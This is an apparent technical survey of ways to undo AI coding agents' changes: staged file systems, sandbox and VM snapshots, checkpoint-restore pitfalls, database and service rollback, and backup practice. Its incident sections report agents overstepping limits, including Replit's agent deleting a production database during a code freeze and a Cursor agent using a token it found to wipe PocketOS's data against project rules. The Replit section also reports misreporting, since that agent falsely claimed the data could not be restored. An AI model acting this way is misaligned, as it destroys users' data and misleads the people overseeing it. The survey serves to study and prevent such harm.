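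If the user commits instead, YoloFS replaces `notes.txt` with stored file 1 and renames the real `results.csv`. Only the user can commit or abort, because the kernel part of YoloFS recognises the agent's processes by their view of the disk and refuses such requests from them. A commit replaces the old contents, so the user still needs a backup to recover from a mistake they overlooked.

By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal and starting a new generation of stored files. If a later command opens an older stored file for writing, YoloFS creates a new version and keeps the old one. The kernel needs only the current map to find files, so a long history doesn't slow it down.

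After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can "travel" to an earlier snapshot, and YoloFS rebuilds the map from the relevant parts of the journal. It also keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what happened. A rollback in ZFS, by contrast, discards everything after the chosen snapshot.

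### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a code-checking program deleted source files. Some of the harmful programs were easy-to-read scripts, some called other scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, attempted the tasks with and without YoloFS. The prompts didn't tell it to look for damage.

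Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it took the program apart, found the problem and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot in 8 tasks. For example, when the code-checking program deleted two files, Claude Code judged this unusual for such a tool and reversed the deletion.

In the other 3 tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. One script copied the source folder to a new location and deleted the original, and another replaced the project's settings and passwords with defaults. The real files were safe in all 11 tasks because the changes were only staged, but in these 3, whether the damage reached the real files depended on the user's review.

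That review could be harder in practice. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file stood out. A large build can change thousands of files, and the agent and the user may both miss one bad deletion among them. Grouping the changes by folder and showing deletions first would probably help.

Another test counted how often the user had to respond across 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file.

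| Setup | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of prompts to the user in Claude Code, but Codex had equally few without it. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS cut the average from 0.8 prompts to zero. For files elsewhere, the average fell only from 1.1 to 0.9.

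The prompts also give the user different information. Codex asks whether it may run a command outside its sandbox, and one of its commands in the test was 330 characters long. YoloFS names the file and the operation, such as reading the SSH key. It holds the command until the user answers, and refuses access if nobody answers in time. The test program approved every request, so these results don't show whether people make better decisions with the clearer prompts.

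YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB staged file at speeds within 2% of Ext4, Linux's usual file system. OverlayFS was 12% to 23% slower than Ext4, except when it had to fetch the data from the disk first. OverlayFS also failed after about 50 snapshots, while YoloFS handled hundreds without slowing down.

In a more realistic test, Zhong and colleagues built the Linux kernel and applied a series of changes to it. YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. The first write to an existing file still requires a copy, so an agent that changes one line in each of many huge files would be delayed longer.

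YoloFS is open source, but it supports only versions 6.8 and 7.0 of the Linux kernel, the defaults in Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. It connects to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI through hooks. It doesn't undo changes to databases or online services, and it relies on other software to resolve conflicts when several agents change the same file. On supported systems, it undoes file changes more completely than the other methods described here. On a Mac or Windows computer, a separate copy of the project serves much the same purpose but provides less detail about each command.

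### A sandbox that rolls back on errors

A sandbox can also undo changes without the agent or the user deciding to. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, treats each command like a database transaction, which either succeeds completely or changes nothing. The sandbox runs harmless commands such as `ls` directly, blocks known destructive ones such as `rm -rf /`, and copies the project folder before running any other command.

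It then checks the command's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means success. If the code is zero, the sandbox keeps the changes and deletes the copy. Otherwise, it restores the copy.

This works well for a package installation that fails halfway, but it doesn't help with a harmful command that succeeds. If the agent runs `rm -r old_runs` and the blocklist doesn't stop it, the command deletes the measurements and returns zero. The sandbox treats this as success and deletes the only copy from which they could have been restored. A cleanup script that removes too much will normally return zero as well, because it ran without errors.

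The rule can also discard good work. A test program usually returns a non-zero exit code when any test fails. If the agent fixes one of two bugs and runs the tests in the same command, the remaining failure makes the sandbox throw away the fix.

Yan reports that the sandbox restored the earlier state in all 20 attempts with failing commands and blocked all 20 blacklisted commands. Another 20 attempts tested whether the sandbox kept valid changes. None of the categories covered a command that did harm and reported success, so the perfect scores don't measure how well the sandbox handles the kind of accident in the earlier example.

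The copying also slows commands more than Yan reports. A package installation took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%, but Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%. Most of the increase came from copying a 250 MB project. At the same rate, a 25 GB project would add about three minutes to every command that needs a copy. Yan's test machine used ZFS, and Yan suggests ZFS snapshots as a faster replacement for copying.

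The rule about when to delete copies would still be wrong even if copying were faster. Keeping each copy until someone has looked at the changes would fix it but use more disk space. The exit code would still be useful as a warning that a command needs attention.

### The report of 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

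Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the developer asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project on the same Windows computer. The existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, which belonged to the working project, instead of removing the junctions themselves. The script's log listed 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror as intended.

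The deletions also reached `.git`. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the damage made the project's history unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

If the account is accurate, several of the protections described above would not have undone the deletion. Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover files that a script deletes from the shell. Git's local history was inside the folder the script was emptying. A sandbox that rolls back only on errors would have kept the deletions if the script ended normally, as a script usually does when its deletions succeed. YoloFS could have held the deletions for review, but it doesn't run on Windows.

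Links can also cause problems for undo software. According to Anthropic, restoring a checkpoint in Claude Code before version 2.1.216 could write and delete files through links. Current versions skip linked files and warn the user. A cleanup script should likewise remove a link without following it. A trial run that only printed each file's real location would have shown paths outside the mirror.

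The script made more than 500 deletions a second, so nobody could have stopped it in time to save much. A copy on another machine would have survived if it could not be reached through the links or with the agent's credentials. If the developer had pushed the project to such a machine that morning, they would have lost only the day's work and any files Git ignored.

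## Restoring a running environment from a snapshot

If the agent changed only the project's files, restoring a copy of them is enough to undo its changes. But agents also install system packages and start servers and other programs that keep running, and restoring the project folder reverses none of this. Undoing everything requires a snapshot of the whole environment, including its memory and running programs. Such a snapshot is much easier to make of a sandbox than of a developer's own computer.

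### What goes wrong when only the files go back

Suppose an agent upgrades a database library on the system, rewrites the project's code to suit it and restarts the development server. The developer dislikes the result and restores the project folder. The folder now holds the old code, but the server is still running the new code from memory, and the new library is still installed. When the developer restarts the server, the old code may fail with the new library, causing an error that neither version of the project had.

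Restarting the whole machine clears its memory, including anything useful in it. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* demonstrates this with a script that writes a file, starts a background program and saves only the disk. After the sandbox resumes, the file is still there, but the program is no longer running.

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how often such losses matter. They replayed recorded agent sessions, crashed the sandbox at a random point in each and restored different parts of it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, restoring only the conversation and files gave a correct result in 28% of tasks with Claude Code and 42% with another agent, iFlow. Crab, their software for saving sandboxes, also restored running programs where necessary and succeeded in every task.

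On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time, because those fixes rarely depend on a program that keeps running. A developer whose agent only edits source code therefore gains little from including memory in the snapshot.

In a separate test of 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, restoring the conversation and files worked in 34% of tasks with a live model, compared with 48% when the recorded commands continued. Although an agent might notice a missing program and restart it, Wu, Chang and colleagues suggest that its attempts at repair can push a session further off course.

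Leftover processes can also stall a session. In one case, an agent's failed attempt to start a virtual machine in QEMU left behind a process that the agent couldn't stop. The process occupied a network port, and the session stalled for about three minutes. The researchers estimate that restoring the sandbox instead of cleaning up by hand would have shortened the session from 434 to 307 seconds.

### How isolation makes complete undo possible

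On a developer's own computer, the agent's programs run alongside the developer's editor and email, so restoring the whole computer would also undo the developer's work. A sandbox separates the agent's programs from the developer's. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on managing agents' changes, notes that the sandbox's boundary "defines which files and processes must be captured and restored together".

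Virtual machines are especially well suited to restoring a running environment. The monitor can pause the machine, save its memory, disk and simulated devices, and later restart it from the saved copy, with programs continuing from where they were. Because isolation keeps the agent's changes inside the machine, restoring the copy can undo them completely, which makes it reasonable to give the agent full rights there.

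*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that Firecracker's own snapshots save memory but not the disk, which the operator has to save separately. The two copies must come from the same moment, or programs will resume with outdated information about their files.

Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot doesn't bring back files the agent deleted from a project folder mounted from the host, because that folder isn't part of the machine's disk. For complete undo, users can either copy the project onto the machine's own disk or pause the machine and snapshot the folder at the same time.

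Whole-environment snapshots don't always need a virtual machine. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* describes how users of Google's Kubernetes service can freeze a gVisor sandbox and later restore its files and memory.

### E2B as a hosted example

E2B lets a program snapshot a sandbox before a risky step and go back if the step fails:

```python
from e2b import Sandbox

sandbox = Sandbox.create()
snapshot = sandbox.create_snapshot()            # files and memory

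# The agent does its risky work here. If the result is bad:

sandbox.kill()                                  # stop the damaged sandbox
sandbox = Sandbox.create(snapshot.snapshot_id)  # start from the saved state
```

According to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, the original sandbox pauses briefly during a snapshot and then resumes. Restoring the snapshot starts a new sandbox, so the harness has to stop the old one. Otherwise the damaged sandbox keeps running, along with anything harmful in it. Taking a snapshot also breaks open network connections, so the harness has to reconnect.

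One snapshot can start many sandboxes, which is useful for trying several solutions in parallel. But the sandboxes all start with identical memory, so a program that generated an ID meant to be unique before the snapshot will have the same ID in every sandbox.

### The cost of a snapshot after every command

Saving the whole environment after every command makes it possible to return to the state after any of them, but the delays add up. The table shows the time for one checkpoint multiplied by 200 commands. Dong and colleagues list ranges for the first two methods. They measured the others on recorded sessions in which agents searched for bug fixes, and they ran E2B's software on their own server. CubeSandbox is another sandbox based on virtual machines.

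| Method | What it saves | One checkpoint | 200 checkpoints | One restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Btrfs or LVM disk snapshot | Files | 10–100 ms | 2–20 s | 10 ms–1 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | Memory and running programs | 200 ms–2 s | 40–400 s | 120–700 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Files, memory and running programs | 840 ms | 168 s | 644 ms |
| E2B | Files, memory and running programs | 1,072 ms | 214 s | 425 ms |
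| DeltaBox | Project files and the agent's programs | 10.83 ms | 2.2 s | 1.86 ms |

In Wu, Chang and colleagues' recordings, the median turn (one model reply and the commands that follow) lasted 3.34 seconds. E2B's 214 seconds would make a session of 200 such turns, which takes about 11 minutes, about a third longer. DeltaBox's 2.2 seconds would not noticeably lengthen the session, because DeltaBox saves while the agent is waiting for the model.

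E2B's delay can be much longer if the software has to save all the memory instead of just the changes. E2B says pausing a sandbox takes about 4 seconds per GiB of memory. At that rate, 200 snapshots of a 4 GiB sandbox would take about 53 minutes.

For ordinary undo, taking fewer snapshots makes more sense. Ten snapshots before risky commands would take about 11 seconds in total at the measured E2B speed, and a developer who only occasionally restores one will hardly care whether that takes 2 or 400 milliseconds. DeltaBox is meant for software that restores snapshots constantly, such as a search that tries many possible fixes.

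### How DeltaBox stacks changes

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the test sessions, each step changed an average of 12% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the stored files.

For files, DeltaBox uses a modified version of OverlayFS, the layered file system described earlier. Ordinary OverlayFS can't change its layers while programs have files open. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the layer with the latest changes and adds an empty one on top. To restore a checkpoint, it switches to that checkpoint's layers, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

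To capture its memory, the agent's program copies itself with the system call `fork`. The copy shares the original's memory, and the kernel duplicates a page only when one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes this copy and restores the checkpoint by making a new running copy from the frozen one. It also writes the memory to disk in the background as a fallback. Restoring from that fallback took 9.29 milliseconds in the tests. A checkpoint becomes available only after DeltaBox has captured both files and memory, and a restored program can't continue until its files are back in place.

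Frozen copies use memory, and without a limit the total grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. A session with 200 checkpoints would need DeltaBox's option to discard old copies and rely on the disk instead. File searches also slow down as layers accumulate. The test sessions had at most 15 layers, while 200 commands that all changed files would create 200 layers.

The speed comparison also favours DeltaBox because it saves less than the virtual-machine products. It doesn't restore the guest kernel or files outside the project it manages, so in the earlier example it might restore the old code but leave the new database library on the system. After hostile code has run with full rights, restoring the entire virtual machine is safer.

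### How Crab decides when to save

Crab reduces overhead by skipping checkpoints that would save nothing new. To identify them, it monitors system calls from the host and checks which processes are running and whether their memory has changed. The command alone isn't enough, because `python script.py` might change a thousand files, start a server or only print a number.

At the end of each turn, Crab looks for changes that remain since the last checkpoint, ignoring short-lived processes that have already finished. Depending on what it finds, it saves nothing, only files, only running programs, or both. It saves while the agent waits for the model. If the model replies before the checkpoint is complete, Crab holds back the reply until then so that the agent can't change anything during the save.

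With Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, Crab saved nothing after 87% of turns, only files after 5% and everything after 8%. To check Crab's decisions, the researchers labelled 2,063 turns from iFlow by hand. Crab missed no changes. It sometimes reported file changes that didn't matter, but these only caused unnecessary checkpoints.

Crab's benefit depends on how many sandboxes share a server. With 16 on a 128-core machine, Claude Code's tasks took about 107 seconds whether the software saved everything after every turn or made no checkpoints. With 96, full checkpoints raised the time from 126 to 476 seconds because the disks couldn't keep up, while the tasks took 127 seconds with Crab. A service with hundreds of sandboxes has good reason to use something like Crab, but a developer with one sandbox can save everything.

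### Why a correct restore can still be unsafe

A snapshot can return every saved byte correctly and still leave the agent acting on false information. Wu, Li and colleagues, whose August 2026 study examined this problem, divide checkpoints by their recovery boundary:

- Framework checkpoints save the conversation and the agent's progress through its task. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, use these.
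- Workspace checkpoints save project files, as Cline and Hermes do.
- Whole-system checkpoints save files, memory and running programs, as E2B does.

Their model divides state into three parts. A restore returns everything the checkpoint covers to its state at the time of the checkpoint. Anything else inside the agent's system keeps its later state or restarts from an earlier one. The outside world, including databases, mailboxes and other people's decisions, stays as it is now. The agent then continues from a combination of states that may never have existed before.

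In the earlier malware example, restoring the checkpoint brings back the infected files, but the passed scan stays in the agent's notes. Checking the scan result and the checkpoint for tampering would not reveal the problem, because both are genuine but the scan was run on different files from the ones restored.

To see how common such problems are, Wu, Li and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five systems, making 1,735 executions. Of these tasks, 241 came from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, whose tasks involve operating systems, databases and a simulated household. In each execution, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five kinds of failure.

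| Failure | Example | Executions affected |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The notes call a settings file valid, but a crash has brought back an unchecked version | 1,166 (67%) |
| Restored parts come from different moments | The conversation records passing tests, but the files predate the fix | 489 (28%) |
| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 198 (11%) |
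| Repeating a step gives a different result | A random selection of tests misses a bug that the first selection caught | 1,174 (68%) |
| The agent loses its record of an outside action | It requests a second cloud key, and nobody keeps track of the first | 40 (2%) |

The next table gives the number of executions with each failure, out of 347 for each system.

| System | Something omitted | Different moments | Outside world changed | Different result | Outside action forgotten |
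|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

E2B avoided the first two failures completely because it saved files and memory together, which strongly supports using whole-system snapshots. Such snapshots helped much less with the other three failures. In half of E2B's executions, the agent took a different path after the restore that could have affected the outcome.

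Hermes and Cline often combined files and conversation from different moments. Hermes restores the chosen files but rolls the conversation back only one turn. Cline's users can probably avoid many of these failures by restoring the files and conversation together.

The researchers counted a difference if it could have changed the task's outcome, so these figures don't measure actual harm. An agent that takes another path may still do the job well. Forgotten outside actions were rare mainly because few tasks involved outside actions. But the failures can be serious. The researchers built attacks based on 30 of them, and all 30 worked.

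### What to do before the agent continues

Files, memory and conversation should all go back to the same moment. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it has to restore the conversation separately, because the sandbox's snapshot doesn't include it. The agent also needs to know about the restore. Guo and colleagues note that an old history can mislead the agent by describing changes that no longer exist, but deleting the history loses useful evidence about what failed. Their software, Planarian, gives the agent a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts.

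Tests and security scans should run again after a restore, even if the agent's notes record a pass. It helps to record each result with the exact version it applies to, such as a Git commit. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 vague references in agents' saved states, most often "now" and "current state", whose meaning can change after a restore.

A restore should also cancel earlier approvals. If a user approved deleting a test database, the agent should ask again, because the approval may no longer fit the situation. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that software should resume only from a checkpoint that current evidence supports, and only with an action that the rules allow from there. The newest checkpoint may not qualify. If a document passed its review at checkpoint A and a later edit failed a check at checkpoint B, the agent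 can resume from A, provided that the review still applies. If no checkpoint is suitable, for example because nobody knows whether an outside action went through, the software should stop and ask.

The proposal depends on already having reliable checks and rules. In practice, it is mainly useful for recording where the agent resumed and why, because a good final document may not show that the agent started from a rejected draft.

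The record of outside actions has to be kept where a restore can't erase it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging every irreversible tool call outside the snapshot. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call has the same intent as a logged one, the software returns the recorded reply without repeating the action. If they differ, for example in the recipient of a payment, it blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns an agent that is about to reuse a credential that has already served its purpose. The weak point is the model's judgement, because a mistaken match could silently cancel an action the user wanted.

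A log in the agent's own checkpoint isn't enough to prevent actions from being repeated or skipped after a restore, whether the software records each action before or after performing it. Wu, Li and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. When the action came first, 90 workflows went wrong, usually by repeating it, and when the record came first, 93 went wrong, usually by skipping an action that had never happened. Preventing these errors requires help from the outside service, such as recognising a repeated request.

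### If the snapshot came after a compromise

Restoring a snapshot also restores any malicious code in it. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the snapshots behind its microVMs include background programs, scheduled jobs and installed packages, so a hidden program that a malicious package started before the snapshot resumes too. The package described earlier runs an attacker's command once the token it stole stops working. The owner will probably have cancelled that token before the restore, so the command could run within about a minute of the restore.

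An older snapshot helps only if it was taken before the compromise, which can be hard to establish because hostile code may wait before doing anything noticeable. After a suspected compromise, building a new sandbox from a template is safer. According to E2B, a template defines a known starting state, while a snapshot "captures whatever state exists at that moment". The template should specify package versions known to be safe so that it doesn't reinstall the malicious package. Any files from the old sandbox need checking before they are copied to the new one.

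Snapshots can also hold passwords and keys long after the task ends. Crabbox, a tool for running jobs on rented machines, advises users to delete checkpoints they no longer need. Users can't delete its Cloudflare container snapshots, which expire 30 days after they were created or last restored, so Crabbox advises replacing any secrets these may contain. A restored sandbox will then need the new keys, because the old ones in its memory and files no longer work.

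## Undoing changes in databases and online services

Isolating or restoring a sandbox does not reverse what the agent's code was permitted to do outside it, such as changing a company's database, charging a customer's card or sending an email. Whether anyone can reverse these actions depends on the system they affected.

### Sorting actions by how far they are reversible

A database can hold some changes in a transaction, which the user can cancel before anyone else sees the changes. Some other actions take effect immediately, but a compensating action, such as a refund, can make up for much of their effect. The remaining actions can be neither undone nor compensated for.

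| Action | What reverses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changing prices in a database, before the transaction ends | Cancelling the transaction | Delays for anyone who wanted to change the same rows |
| Starting a cloud server | Deleting the server | The charge for the time it ran |
| Charging a card | A refund | Fees, and a customer who may have noticed |
| Emailing a confidential file | Nothing | Whatever the reader learned |

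*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist, the person undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup that only the hosting company can restore fails the second condition, and the company might take two days to reply.

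Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help sort 536 agent tools into five classes. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they judged that 31 allow exact restoration and put 115 in the most severe class, which includes disclosing data to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, 75 stayed the same and 67 became more severe. Part of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have noticed the change. When an action's class is unclear, it is safer to assume the action can't be undone.

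### Two ways to undo a database change

GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change, and the user picks one for each request.

With the first, GoEx makes the change inside a transaction and leaves the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. If the user rejects it, the database restores the old values itself, so the guarantee that the change is undone doesn't depend on the model.

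Keeping a transaction open until a developer reviews the agent's changes can block other people's work, because databases commonly lock the rows that an open transaction has changed. If the agent changes the price of a bowl and the developer goes to lunch before reviewing it, a colleague who tries to correct the same price has to wait or gets an error. Customers usually keep seeing the old price in the meantime. The transaction also covers only its own database, so cancelling it doesn't recall any emails the agent has sent to customers about the new price.

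With the other method, GoEx completes the change immediately and has the model write a second operation to reverse it. Nobody has to wait, but Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal is not guaranteed to work.

Suppose a shop's owner asks the agent to raise every price below €10 to €10. The agent runs this command:

```sql
UPDATE products SET price = 10 WHERE price < 10;
```

To write the reversal, the model receives the command and the database's structure. It therefore knows that products have prices but not what the prices were. It might guess that they were €8:

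```sql
UPDATE products SET price = 8 WHERE price = 10;
```

| Product | Original price | After the update | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | €6 | €10 | €8 |
| Bowl | €8 | €10 | €8 |
| Plate | €10 | €10 | €8 |

Only the bowl's price is right. The plate's price, which the update never changed, is now wrong too. A more capable model would not help, because after the update the database no longer contains the information needed to tell the three products apart.

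GoEx tests each reversal before relying on it, but the test could easily miss this error. Copying a large database into a container would take a lot of resources, so the model generates a small one with the same structure. If that database contains a single product at €8, the reversal passes the test.

The solution is to save the old values before changing them. In PostgreSQL, a common database, the agent could run:

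```sql
BEGIN;
LOCK TABLE products IN SHARE ROW EXCLUSIVE MODE;  -- no other changes until COMMIT
CREATE TABLE old_prices AS
  SELECT id, price FROM products WHERE price < 10;
UPDATE products SET price = 10 WHERE price < 10;
COMMIT;

-- To undo it later:
UPDATE products SET price = old_prices.price
FROM old_prices
WHERE products.id = old_prices.id AND products.price = 10;
```

The lock now lasts only a moment. The condition in the last line skips any product whose price someone has since changed. Without it, the undo would overwrite that person's change. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated the same danger with a table the agent had created. After someone else added a row, dropping the table returned the database to its state before the agent started, but destroyed the other person's row.

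An open transaction is simplest for a change the user will review within seconds. Saving the old values is better if the review will take longer. A reversal that the model writes from the structure alone is worth using only if the user can tolerate losing the data.

### Reversing calls to online services

Online services rarely let an outside program hold a transaction open, so GoEx keeps a table that pairs each action with a reverse action. When the user wants to undo an action, GoEx looks it up in the table. If the action isn't there, the model writes a reverse call, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once".

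A single failed undo can be expensive if it involves a large payment. An undo that has worked before may also fail the next time. For example, if the agent cancels a hotel booking by mistake, it can book again only if the hotel still has rooms.

Each pair of an action and its reverse must also be specific. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete a Slack message" is not enough to reverse "send a Slack message", because the delete function may take the number of messages as an argument. A wrong number would remove messages that other people wrote. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to actions they know to be reversible.

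Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi, however, put deliberately sending content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete it. The stricter view is right for anything confidential, but deletion is good enough for a message with a typing error.

Where no reverse action exists, GoEx falls back on damage confinement, the limits on permissions described earlier.

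Undoing a task with several steps takes several reverse actions in the right order, which database researchers call a saga. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes two systems that apply this idea to language models. SagaLLM writes the reverse actions while planning the task, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. *POLAR* objects that people can check such a rollback only after it has run. Its own method looks for a reverse sequence before each call and rejects calls that are not reversible enough.

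### How reliably agents recover

Direct measurements of how often model-written reversals work are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could recover when a service carried out a request but its reply got lost. The study ran each task with and without this fault, for 2,880 pairs of runs. Agents completed 84% of the tasks without the fault, but recovered from it in only 47% of the tasks they could otherwise complete.

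The main tests used two small Llama models, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how the best current agents would perform, but commercial models also showed a gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault in it. The usual mistake was to repeat an action that had already succeeded. The agents recovered every time when the service could recognise a repeated request, but only three of the 12 tasks involved such a service.

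One of the recovery methods kept a local log of actions but had no reverse actions and no way to check the service to find out what had happened. It recovered in 44% of cases, hardly better than the 43% for retrying. Such a log would also be a poor basis for undo, because an agent that doesn't know whether a charge went through may refund money the customer never paid.

A documented reversal may work in most situations but not all. The usual way to undo a commit in Git is a "soft reset", which moves the history back and keeps the files. Waghmare and Sufi found that if the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the soft reset did not restore the unfinished merge. A compensating action can also fail halfway through. Sah and colleagues list this as a possible fault, but their experiments cover only faults in the original action.

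### When the undo buffer is full

Undo software needs a limit on how much old data it saves, because that data takes up space. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security framework for AI assistants whose rollback buffer can use up to half of the computer's memory by default. On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the buffer can hold 8 GB. If each of an agent's actions requires saving 3 GB of old data, the buffer has room for two actions, and saving the data for a third would require discarding some of what it already holds.

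Once the software drops the old values saved for an action, it can no longer undo that action, so it should get the user's agreement before dropping them. When the buffer is full, the software can ask the user to accept the oldest change as final, move the saved values to disk, or refuse new actions until there is room. Silently discarding the oldest entry would be the worst choice, because a long task could push out an early mistake before anyone had looked at it. A buffer that exists only in memory is also lost if the program crashes.

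### Replit: the restore that was supposed to be impossible

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so restoring it was impossible.

This was false. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) also reported that Lemkin recovered the data, but that he did so manually. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback included database changes.

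An agent's claim that data is gone is a poor reason to stop looking for it. Someone who believes the claim may rebuild the database by hand or let the saved versions expire. The hosting company's documentation and support staff are better sources on whether the data can be restored, and it helps to read the restore instructions before an accident.

Replit's chief executive said the agent should never have been able to delete production data, and the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can now restore a production database to an earlier point in the last 7 days on the Core plan, or the last 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. This doesn't restore the program's code, so the customer has to restore the matching code separately.

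### PocketOS: the database and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, have given first-hand accounts of what happened.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a test system when a password problem stopped it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The company had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know it could delete live data. The project's rules also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands.

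Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token was the customer's own and that the agent found it on the user's machine. Crane says the token was so powerful because Railway offered no way to limit one. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious.

They also describe the backups differently. Crane reports that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so a single request deleted both, and PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. The payment service was still charging some new customers who were missing from the restored database.

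According to Abdelwahab, deleting the volume also made its backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab does not say which backup Railway used. Crane's post, which many news reports quoted, predates the recovery, so its statement that three months of bookings were gone describes only the first weekend.

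PocketOS was fortunate that its host could recover the data, because the backups PocketOS could see and control offered no protection. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) has since added the same delay to the API, and Abdelwahab says it now applies to the backups too.

### The Swedish television series

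In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Its sources said the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edit (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). At the time, the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown.

TV4 then investigated and found that no AI was involved. It blamed human error and a failed backup (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The loss therefore shouldn't count as an agent incident, but it is still a useful test of a backup. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the programme again. The premiere moved from 22 November (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*) to 2027.

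The production had protected the material it could not film again but not the work it had added. A company that uses agents can make the same mistake if it carefully backs up its original data but not the months of corrections people have made to it.

### Rules for backups, deletions and approvals

The agent's credentials should not allow it to delete or overwrite the backups. This usually means keeping backups in a separate account, because a token that gives access to the original may also give access to a copy in the same account. Files on a personal computer need the same separation. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes while renumbering pages. Baude recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

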